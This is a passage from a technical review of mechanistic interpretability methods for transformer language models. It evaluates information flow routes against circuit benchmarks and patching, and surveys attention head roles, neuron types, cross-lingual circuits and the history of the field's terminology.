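Mueller and colleagues conclude that routes tend to do worse than attribution methods but "significantly better than random circuits in most cases". This is generous, because routes beat random circuits in eight of the eleven combinations, but by 0.10 or more in only five, and did worse than random in the other three. On a second, private test set, the ARC challenge result improved to 0.53, but routes remained worse than random on indirect objects in Gemma-2 (0.75 against 0.70) and Llama-3.1 (0.89 against 0.75).

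The route circuits in Llama-3.1 score 0.83, which is worse than the 0.75 of a method that recovers nothing. At some sizes, they must therefore have pushed the logit difference below its fully ablated value. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the search found the important part of the graph and added some unimportant parts.

Routes did best on arithmetic, where the counterfactual changes both numbers, whereas in the indirect object task it changes only one name. Changing more of the input probably changes more of what the components write, so importance measured in the original run overlaps more with importance measured by comparing the two runs. This can't be the whole explanation, because routes did much better on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small than in the larger models.

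In another test, Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to perform the indirect object task using a simplified version of the published circuit, so the circuit's edges were known. They then checked whether each method scored these edges above the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing should therefore give about 0.5, and random scores gave 0.44.

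Routes reached 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs. The best method, a variant of EAP-IG that varies internal activations instead of token vectors, reached 0.81. So the route score carries information about which edges belong to a circuit. However, the small model learned only this task and probably has few of the general-purpose components that attract routes in a real language model. The test is also odd in that patching every edge exactly scored only 0.28, well below chance.

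### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop then ran an open competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The organisers included Hosein Mohebbi, who co-invented Value Zeroing, and Gabriele Sarti, who co-wrote the Primer, as well as Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov from circuit analysis. The report gives information flow routes as an example method for the task, but no team entered a method of this kind. The results tables also omit the existing score for routes.

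The entries mostly improved on gradient methods. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several such methods, in some cases adding Edge Pruning, and got the highest CPR, 2.43, on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), kept the EAP-IG scores but chose edges from them differently. They recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also replaced greedy circuit building with an optimisation that looks for the best connected graph. This improved on the greedy baseline in almost all the combinations they tried.

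On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best entries had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.43 for routes on the same private test set. Routes depend on a greedy search, so a better way of choosing edges might help them more than it helped EAP-IG. The competition did not test this. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

### Is the test fair to routes?

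The benchmark measures contrastive importance, so a circuit can leave out any head that writes the same vector on the original and counterfactual inputs without affecting its score. Information flow routes cannot identify these heads, because they would produce the same graph whatever counterfactual the benchmark used. EAP-IG, by contrast, calculates its scores from the same type of counterfactual inputs that later supply the replacement values. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found with counterfactuals do better partly because they are found under conditions similar to those of the evaluation. Two of them, Hanna and Belinkov, had also developed the winning method.

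Benchmarks that need counterfactual pairs also put information flow routes at a disadvantage by leaving out the material for which routes are most useful. *Beyond Patching* points out that such pairs are feasible for templated tasks but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

Some methods exist in versions with and without counterfactual inputs, so we can estimate how much the missing counterfactual matters. Averaged over the eleven combinations, EAP has a CMD of 0.08 with counterfactual inputs and 0.19 with averages. The second score is worse, but still far better than the 0.61 for routes. The comparison is imperfect because EAP still starts from the logit difference between two answers, while routes don't use a predicted word.

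A shared-task entry gives a second estimate. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the logits. They calculate how a path's removal changes the message that each component on it passes to the next, while everything off the path stays the same. One version removes the path's contribution, and the other replaces it with the contribution from the counterfactual input. These are the CMD scores:

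| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Object colours, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Path replaced from counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Brunello and colleagues explain the gap in GPT-2 small by saying that removal finds edges relevant to the task but not those relevant to the counterfactual. The circuits they compared with Wang and colleagues' published circuit contained 97.5% of its nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. For this model, then, roughly two-thirds of the distance between the routes' score and the best score could come from the missing counterfactual. In Qwen-2.5 the counterfactual made almost no difference, perhaps because the search covered too few paths in a deeper model.

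Generic edges can also do only limited harm. An edge that carries the same vector on both inputs takes up space in the circuit but doesn't change its output. Such edges could easily crowd out the useful ones in a circuit with 1% of the model's edges. They are a weak explanation for poor results in a circuit with half the model's edges, and large circuits largely determine the CMD score. Routes that contained the task's edges as well as many generic ones should therefore do reasonably well on CMD, but the routes in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 did not.

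Ferrando and Voita present routes as showing the important part of the network for a prediction, and most readers will take this to mean that the prediction depends on it. Ablation is the standard way to check such a claim. The stronger defence of routes is that they are not causal claims and only describe which vectors went into the final one, which would make ablation irrelevant. But without some test of this kind, it would be hard to say what makes one route better than another.

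The fairest test would still use ablation, but with replacement values that don't favour a particular contrast. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that average values give more complete circuits than values from paired prompts. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies this name to the last token. Replacing that part's values with averages over many prompts would show that the model needs it.

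*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same faithfulness formula with averages. It also measures completeness by ablating the circuit itself and checking that none of the behaviour remains. The average should come from ordinary text rather than the task's own sentences, because an average over sentences that all end in a name would still contain whatever promotes names in general. The published MIB tables don't include such a test of routes. In the closest experiments, Kervadec and colleagues replaced unselected edges with zeros, but they used different edge scores.

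Faithfulness scores are not fully reliable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method and checks how well they reproduce the model's answers on new inputs. Sometimes the more faithful circuit did worse. In such pairs, for one method with zeros as replacements, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Errors of this size could change the ranking of methods with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.61 and 0.07.

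### CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library of thirteen circuit-finding methods. One of them, eap-ifr, is a version of information flow routes. The library lists it among seven less-tested methods and, oddly, as one that needs counterfactual prompts. Seth and colleagues compared only the other six methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, so their results include no score for routes.

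The comparison is relevant to whether a method without counterfactuals can pass a faithfulness test. The table reports faithfulness with counterfactual replacement values ("patching") and with zeros ("zeros"). The last column gives the share of 15 heads from the known circuit that appear among a method's top 15 components.

| Method | Needs a counterfactual | Patching | Zeros | Known heads found |
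|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | yes | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG) | yes | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| ACDC | yes | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | no | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| CD-T | no | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

CD-T is the closest of these to routes. It uses only forward passes, splitting each vector into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carrying both through the model. It scored well on both kinds of faithfulness but found none of the known heads, because 12 of its top 15 components were feed-forward blocks. Its good faithfulness scores weaken the argument that a method without a counterfactual must fail such tests.

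The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the replacement value. EAP-GP ties for first place with counterfactual values and comes fifth with zeros. Adapting a method for a comparison may also affect its score. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to forcing its edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to the search itself, and Mueller and colleagues had to make a comparable conversion for routes.

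### Breaking a route

One can also test an extracted graph by disabling it and leaving the rest of the model intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this a test of necessity, as opposed to sufficiency. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) applied it in *Attention as a Routing Graph* to a method that resembles information flow routes. The method scores each attention edge by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, keeps the 15 highest-scoring edges into the last position, and repeats the step backwards for up to four hops. It ignores feed-forward blocks, the residual connection and attention to the start-of-text token.

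Manvi and Tajreen then set the attention weights of these edges to zero and rescaled the remaining weights. For comparison, they did the same to ten random sets with equally many edges. One task was to continue a repeated pattern, as induction heads do, and the other was indirect object identification. The table shows how far the score fell, in logits, over 100 prompts each, and for how many prompts the random edges mattered at least as much as the extracted ones:

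| Task | Model | Average edges removed | Fall, extracted edges | Fall, random edges | Prompts where random did as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern | GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Repeated pattern | GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Repeated pattern | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
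| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The differences are large, and extraction took one forward pass, compared with 145 for patching every head in GPT-2 small. But the random sets are a weak control. As Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge, most attention edges have tiny weights, so removing the extracted ones takes away far more total attention than removing random ones. They did not measure how much of the gap this explains. A uniform sample probably also contains many edges that can't affect the answer, such as last-layer edges into earlier tokens. A stronger control would trace random paths back from the last position and match the total attention removed.

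This test is also much easier to pass than MIB's. Removing a few essential edges makes the model fail even if the extracted set misses most of the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues distrust scores based on removing a circuit. Manvi and Tajreen's results are consistent with this limitation. On the repeated-pattern task, three heads known to take part in induction appeared in almost every extracted set, while later ones appeared only sometimes.

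The result supports the general approach of tracing attention back from the answer more than it supports information flow routes in particular. The edge score is closer to the vector norms of Kobayashi and colleagues than to ALTI. Manvi and Tajreen also cite Ferrando and Voita's paper among methods that find circuits by repeated intervention, although information flow routes were designed to avoid it.

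## General and specialised components: what routes show across ordinary text

Information flow routes don't need matched pairs of sentences, so a researcher can compute edge scores for thousands of ordinary sentences and find which components matter in general. Ferrando and Voita did this for Llama 2-7B. The idea of describing what individual heads do across a corpus came from machine translation, where Voita had worked on it five years earlier.

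### Head roles in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They ranked the encoder's 48 attention heads, eight in each of six layers, using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among the components at each step. In every layer, a few heads received far more credit than the rest, and most of those few had a recognisable role.

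Positional heads give their largest attention weight to the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads follow a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Since subjects often come right before their verbs, a head could seem to track this relation just by attending to the previous token. Voita and colleagues therefore counted a head as syntactic only if it beat a rule that always picks the most common relative position by at least 10%. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule. They also found that one head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

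To find out whether the other heads mattered, they gave each head a gate and trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. They measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Removing 44 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.25 points on subtitles, and removing 38 lowered it by 0.15 on WMT, a harder standard dataset. Heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last. DiffMask later used the same type of gate on input tokens.

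Pruning is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone. But the encoder kept training while the gates closed, and some roles moved between heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntax as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a model can work with, which may be fewer than the original model used. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds similar redundancy in a simplified mathematical model, where roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is enough.

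Another role is attending across the tokens, or subwords, that make up a single word. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) made the roles of a translation model's attention heads easier to see by replacing the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the current token, but when a word had several subwords, it often spread its weight over them. It kept 99.09% of its weight within the current word. Correia and colleagues did not test how much the translations depended on this head.

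### A thousand sentences through Llama 2

Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For every token in 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, Ferrando and Voita recorded the share of each head and each feed-forward block in the vectors at that position. A head's share is the sum of its sub-edges:

$$\Big(\sum_j e^{1,1}_{i,j},\;\dots,\;\sum_j e^{32,32}_{i,j},\;e^{\text{ffn}_1}_i,\;\dots,\;e^{\text{ffn}_{32}}_i\Big)$$

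This gives 1,056 numbers per token. They are the edge scores used to extract routes, but without the backward search, so they cover only what enters the current position. If one head writes information at an earlier token and a later head reads it, the first head's contribution is counted at the earlier token.

Ferrando and Voita then plotted these lists with t-SNE, a technique that places points on a plane so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, formed groups by part of speech. Content words mostly fell into one large cloud, with verbs somewhat apart from nouns. The pattern was weaker when they coloured the same points by the part of speech of the *next* word. The first subwords of words were also clearly separated from later ones, and numbers likewise split into first digits and later digits.

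They conclude that the model has typical routes for function words, and that one could infer these words' part of speech from the shares fairly accurately. They did not train a classifier to measure this, and a t-SNE plot can't replace one. t-SNE distorts larger distances and can merge groups that are separate in the original 1,056 dimensions, so content words might be separable too. Function words are also few and very frequent. If "the" accounts for most of the determiners, a group of similar lists for "the" would look like a group for determiners. A better test would be to train a classifier on some determiners and see whether it recognises others.

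A more surprising outlying group consisted almost entirely of the first full stop in a text (823 of 826 points). At these tokens, the heads and feed-forward blocks contribute almost nothing between the first few layers and the last few. For later tokens, the position functions much like the special token that marks the start of a text. This happens even when the full stop belongs to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". In an earlier version of the paper, Ferrando and Voita cite concurrent work by Nicola Cancedda suggesting that an early feed-forward block causes this behaviour. A template-based study would probably have missed the behaviour, since few people would think to write a template about the first full stop.

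### What a feed-forward block's share measures

Averaged over the corpus, heads and feed-forward blocks were most active in the lower layers. The last feed-forward block also had a large share, which Ferrando and Voita take as a sign that it changes the representation considerably.

The feed-forward figures are easy to misread. Only two vectors enter the node after a feed-forward block, so ALTI's formula becomes much simpler. Let $x$ be the vector before the block, $f$ what the block adds and $y=x+f$ the result. The distance between $f$ and $y$ is then the length of $x$, so the block's score before scaling is

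$$\max(0,\;\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert x\rVert_1)$$

The score is the amount by which the block increases the vector's L1 length. A block that turns $(3,1)$ into $(2,2)$ scores zero because both vectors have an L1 length of 4, even though the block has removed the difference between the two entries. The last block's large share shows that it lengthens the vector, but this alone is little evidence of its effect on the prediction, because the model rescales the vector before computing the logits.

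### Previous-token and subword-merging heads

Ferrando and Voita next looked for the head roles known from translation, defining them by what a head contributes instead of by its attention weights.

A previous-token head takes more than half of its contribution from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. A subword-merging head has to meet two conditions, each in at least 70% of cases. At later subwords, it must take more than half of its contribution from earlier subwords of the same word. At the first subword, its total share must be no more than 0.005%. Previous-token heads don't count as subword-merging heads, which makes sense because the previous token and the earlier subword are the same token at the second subword of a word.

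They again measured importance by counting how often each head was active, with a threshold of 0.01. The model had several previous-token heads, and almost all were by far the most active heads in their layers. It also had several subword-merging heads in the lower layers, which were also among the most active there. These heads explain the split between first and later subwords in the t-SNE plot. They are inactive at first subwords by definition, but their existence and high activity are still informative.

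The same roles appear in translation encoders and in a much larger decoder trained to predict the next token. But Ferrando and Voita did not remove the heads, whereas the translation study did. Their result shows that these heads regularly contribute to the model's vectors, but not how much worse the model would predict without them.

### Heads for code, arithmetic and other languages

Some heads that contribute little on ordinary web text might matter for particular kinds of text. To find them, Ferrando and Voita averaged each component's share over 1,000 sentences from each of several domains, including code, addition and subtraction problems, and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish.

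The important heads differed between code, addition and non-English text. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one. The earlier version of the paper also reports finding heads for non-English text in general but none for a single language, perhaps because the training data contained too little of each language.

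Heads that behave very differently can have the same average share. A head that supplies 30% of the vector at one token in twenty and nothing elsewhere averages 1.5%, the same as a head that supplies 1.5% at every token. Counting how often each head is active would distinguish the two, but the domain comparison uses averages. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect depends on context and that heads can interfere with a prediction as well as support it. An average of shares that are never negative can't show either effect.

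Arithmetic problems also contain many digits and follow a few fixed patterns, so a head that is active on them might handle digits in general rather than arithmetic. Comparing sums with other text full of numbers, such as sports results, would help to separate these explanations. The importance of the feed-forward blocks falls to zero in some layers on arithmetic problems, but by the formula above, this could mean that the blocks change the vector without lengthening it.

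### Reading what a head can write

Ferrando and Voita also examined the specialised heads without running any text. A head converts each vector it reads with the combined matrix $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

$$xW_{OV}=\sum_i (x\,u_i\,\sigma_i)\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern that the head can detect in its input, and $v_i$ is what the head writes when it detects that pattern. The strength of this output scales with $\sigma_i$. Applying the logit lens to $v_i$ gives the words associated with it.

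One code head, in layer 19, had a part associated with "return", "returns" and "returned". Another, in layer 17, had separate parts for Apple software ("iOS", "Xcode"), Java and Android. A head active on non-English text had parts associated with French and Italian words. A second non-English head was less clear-cut, with a part for "Sydney" and "Queensland".

A head's activity and its weights point to the same topic, which is encouraging. However, the examples come from selected heads and selected parts of their matrices, with no count of how many other heads would look equally meaningful. The decomposition also does not determine the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$, because reversing both gives the same matrix, so whether a head promotes or suppresses "return" depends on the input.

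### Neurons that detect a single word

Feed-forward blocks consist of thousands of neurons, and a single share for the whole block doesn't show what individual neurons do. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, had already studied them in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Most OPT neurons are either exactly zero or active, so the researchers could record when each one switched on. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never switched on across over 20 million tokens of varied text. All layers with many of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. The largest model also had 5,351 token detectors, neurons that respond almost only to a few forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Over 80% of these detectors write a vector that points away from the word they detect,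 while promoting likely next words. Other neurons respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them together cover every position. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, perhaps because it normalises vectors after each block instead of before.

The token detectors show why the feed-forward score matters. Removing information about the current word is useful, but if doing so shortens the vector, the block gets a share of zero.

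### English and Chinese in one model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used routes to test whether a model handles the same grammatical task with the same components in two languages. They ran BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, on 50 indirect object sentences in English and 50 in Chinese, and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared the English sentences with an English past-tense task, and the correlation was 0.48.

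Path patching gave a similar result, with mostly the same heads playing the same roles in both languages. Zhang and colleagues note that information flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components. The control fits this, since two quite different tasks shared many active heads. Zhang and colleagues suspect these heads would appear in a wide range of tasks.

The study did not report how strongly two samples of English sentences correlate with each other, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between 0.72 and 1 comes from the language. Such a control mattered in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement, where circuits based on common and rare words overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of equally common words.

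Routes were more useful on the past-tense task. The prompt is a text such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which the model should continue with "walked". Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so there is no wrong verb form to compare with and no matching pair of sentences for patching. Routes still showed that some heads in the later layers of Qwen2-0.5B, another small multilingual model, were often active in English but hardly ever in Chinese.

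Zhang and colleagues then removed several groups of components. They had found the past-tense heads by path patching and the copy heads by checking which heads promoted the verb itself:

| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4 and 19.5) | Past-tense verb keeps about the same rank, present-tense verb rises 83 places | Correct verb rises 5 places |
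| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4 and 21.13) | Past-tense verb falls 142 places | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Feed-forward blocks from layer 20 up | Past tense ranks above present tense in 47% of cases, down from 97% | Correct verb comes first in 24% of cases, down from 25% |

The results of removing the heads are consistent with the routes, in which head 19.4 was often active only in English and head 21.3 in both languages. It is sensible to use routes to find where two languages may differ and interventions to test whether the difference matters. The Chinese evidence is weaker because the intact model ranked the correct verb first only about a quarter of the time.

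### Following heads through training

Extracting routes also takes little enough compute to repeat as a model learns. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published many checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The study extracted routes for 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", from 40 checkpoints about 5,000 training steps apart and from the finished model.

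They called a head general if it appeared in the routes for more than 10% of the tokens in these sentences, on average. Other heads passed 10% only on the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, or only on the answer to a single fact. The number of active heads grew in every group:

| Heads | Early in training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
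| Specific to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads (of 1,024) | 113 | 423 |

The total for the finished model also includes a few heads that were active mainly on the names of subjects and answers. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and later develops specialised ones. The counts support this, but the threshold for edges stayed the same throughout, so heads would also cross it more often if attention supplied a larger part of each vector as training went on.

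They also report that the heads specific to one fact change roles most often. Of the heads that were in this group at the last checkpoint before the finished model or in the finished model itself, only 20% were in it both times. But that checkpoint comes from step 200,000 and the finished model from step 651,581, so more than two-thirds of the training took place between them. Some of the apparent turnover could also be noise, because an answer may be only one token long, and then a single edge just above the threshold is enough to put a head in this group.

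The feed-forward blocks looked much more stable, and most counted as general. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may result from treating thousands of neurons as one component. They did not compare the routes with patching, which would have taken too much compute for 40 checkpoints of a model this size.

### Subject and verb in English and Spanish

Ferrando, who co-developed information flow routes, turned to interventions for a narrower question about grammar. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, makes a verb agree with its subject. For English, they used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They patched values from one sentence into the other and measured how far the model's preference between "has" and "have" shifted.

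Information about the subject reached the last position mainly through the attention block in layer 13, where head 7 had the largest effect. Most of the direct contribution to the verb came from later feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the same layer. A single neuron in that block, neuron 2069, accounted for much of the contribution. It promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, and the head's output raises or lowers that value. The head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated clearly along one direction.

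The results for Spanish sentences were nearly the same, and the same head was the most important. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found in English and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model switch to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects made it switch to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions hardly changed, so the intervention seems to have been fairly specific.

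Routes would probably have missed most of this. The head's output differs in direction between singular and plural subjects, so the head might appear in routes equally often for both. The head also draws on many tokens at once, so each sub-edge could be too small to pass the threshold.

Two other Gemma models each had a head with a similar role. But in Gemma 2 2B, adding or subtracting the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. The study covers one family of models and two related European languages, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà warn that the result may not hold for more distant languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines the question in 29 languages, including four with no visible agreement in the forms tested.

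## The Primer and the shared vocabulary of the two traditions

Before Ferrando used patching to study verb agreement, he co-wrote the Primer, a survey that treats patching and attribution as parts of one subject. The Primer introduces the main techniques for studying the inside of transformers, concentrating on decoders that generate text. Ferrando and colleagues posted it at the end of April 2024 and revised it in May and October.

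The Primer groups the techniques by purpose. Researchers use methods for localising behaviour, such as attribution, patching and circuit analysis, to find the inputs or components responsible for a prediction. They use methods for decoding information to find what a vector contains. These include the logit lens, probes, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The Primer then surveys the mechanisms researchers had found with both kinds of method.

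Keeping these questions apart is useful because a vector can contain information that the model does not use. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many early probing methods, when poorly controlled, seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Conversely, patching can show that a head matters without showing what it passes on.

Later surveys vary in how closely they follow this division. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) both count probing and the logit lens among the methods for locating behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is closer to the Primer, with separate chapters for circuits and for decoding intermediate vectors.

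### One notation for both

Papers on attribution and papers on circuits often describe the same quantity in different symbols. The Primer uses a single notation, in which the vector that head $h$ carries from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$v=a^{h}_{i,j}\,x_j\,W^{h}_{V}W^{h}_{O}$$

Many of the measures in earlier sections are different calculations with this vector. In the example of "is" and "are", component B wrote $(0.5,1)$ into a stream that ended as $y=(3.5,0.5)$. If that output is $v$, the calculations give:

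| Question | Calculation | Result | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the vector? | $\lVert v\rVert$ | 1.12 | Vector norms |
| How close is it to the sum? | $\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-v\rVert_1$ | 0.5 | ALTI and routes, before scaling |
| How much does it add to "is"? | $vU_{\text{is}}$ | 2 | Direct logit attribution |
| How much does it favour "is" over "are"? | $v(U_{\text{is}}-U_{\text{are}})$ | 2 | Logit difference |
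| What happens without it? | Replace $v$ with zeros and run the rest of the model | Logit difference falls from 1 to −1 | Patching with zeros |

The last result assumes that no later component responds to the change. The other four calculations need just the original run.

### Who uses the Primer

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, names the Primer among the surveys it builds on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Primer in its references. Zhang and colleagues rely on it more directly, citing it when they define mechanistic interpretability, basing their diagram of a transformer block on one of its figures, and using similar symbols. They also follow the Primer in writing the product of the value and output matrices as $W_VW_O$, whereas Elhage and colleagues write $W_OW_V$.

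The borrowed diagram is the best evidence here of the Primer's influence, since a citation shows only that authors knew of it. Zhang and colleagues also criticise foundational surveys of this kind for treating the field as an observational science and saying little about how to improve a model.

Other European researchers were attempting a similar synthesis. Mohebbi, Alishahi and colleagues (2024), a group from Tilburg and Amsterdam that included Michael Hanna and Willem Zuidema, taught a tutorial on "Transformer-specific" interpretability at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. They contrasted methods that exploit the transformer's structure with methods that work on any model, such as gradients and blank-out. ALTI and direct logit attribution both belong to the first group, because they depend on the transformer's additive structure.

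### Where the Primer joins the traditions

The two traditions overlap closely in the Primer's treatment of patching. Ferrando and colleagues treat patching with zeros, averages or values from another prompt as one operation with different replacement values. This is why Value Zeroing, which came from research on context mixing, appears there alongside zero ablation from circuit research.

The Primer also prefers the term "intervention" to "ablation" for replacing an activation. The broader term fits better because ablation means removal, while a value from another prompt also brings in new information, as when a patched feed-forward output changes the answer from "Italy" to "France".

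The Primer gives several names for activation patching, and authors also use the term for opposite experiments. In the version described earlier, the experimenter puts a value from the counterfactual input into the run on the original prompt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define patching as the reverse, putting a value from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one and measuring how far the right answer returns.

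Corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite results. Suppose a model answers correctly if either head A or head B supplies the right name, and both do so on the original prompt. Corrupting A doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies the name, but restoring A in a corrupted run brings back the right answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting A destroys the answer and restoring A alone has no effect. A paper that reports "patching A had no effect" must therefore specify whether it corrupted or restored A.

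The Primer presents contrastive attribution beside the logit difference, and both subtract the foil's logit from the target's. Treating them together makes it easier to see that a patching experiment involves two separate choices. The researcher chooses a foil, which determines the preference being explained, and a counterfactual input, which determines what the original run is compared with. In the indirect object task, the foil is "John", but the counterfactual sentence contains three other names.

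The Primer places information flow routes under circuit analysis, as a "patch-free" form of context mixing. This placement is open to dispute because Wang and colleagues test a circuit by replacing everything outside it, and nobody had published such a test of routes when the Primer appeared. Ferrando, who co-wrote the Primer, had also co-invented the method, so the placement reflects its developers' view and is not evidence that circuit researchers had accepted it.

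### Where ten terms came from

Two of the terms in the table below need a short explanation. Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies. Before scaling and the softmax, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}=x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}$$

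The QK and OV "circuits" are each a product of two matrices within one head, unlike the circuit for a task, which can include dozens of heads. Zhang and colleagues call these products QK and OV *units*, which avoids confusing the two senses of "circuit".

Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features could be placed 120 degrees apart. Each would interfere with the others, since the dot product of any two unit vectors in this arrangement is −0.5. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts.

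The table separates the origin of an idea from the origin of its name where the two differ.

| Term | Origin | Early source | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mixing | NLP analysis | Kobayashi and colleagues measured a mixing ratio in 2021; the Value Zeroing paper used the phrase in its title in 2023 | The Primer's term for methods such as ALTI, extended to routes |
| Positional head | NLP analysis | Voita and colleagues, 2019 | Circuit researchers usually say "previous token head" |
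| Subword-merging head | NLP analysis | Correia and colleagues described the behaviour in 2019; Ferrando and Voita used the name in 2024 | A head role found with routes |
| Contrastive explanation | NLP analysis, after earlier use in philosophy | Work on text classifiers in 2021; Yin and Neubig on language models in 2022 | Attribution to inputs; circuit researchers use the logit difference |
| Faithfulness, as distinct from plausibility | NLP analysis | In use by 2020; the first source is uncertain | In circuit research, often a score for how much behaviour a circuit preserves |
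| Activation patching | NLP analysis, using ideas from causal inference | Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues applied the method in 2020 | The main tool of circuit research |
| Residual stream | Circuit research | Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Common in both traditions |
| QK and OV circuits | Circuit research | Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Common in surveys, sometimes as "units" |
| Induction head | Circuit research | Elhage and colleagues in 2021; a longer study by Olsson and colleagues in 2022 | A standard example of a circuit |
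| Superposition | Circuit research | Demonstrated in small models by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 | A common reason for using sparse autoencoders |

The term "faithfulness" has changed meaning the most. In NLP, an explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. A circuit's faithfulness score measures only how well the circuit reproduces the model's output, so a circuit could score well even if the description of its heads is completely wrong.

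### What counts as mechanistic?

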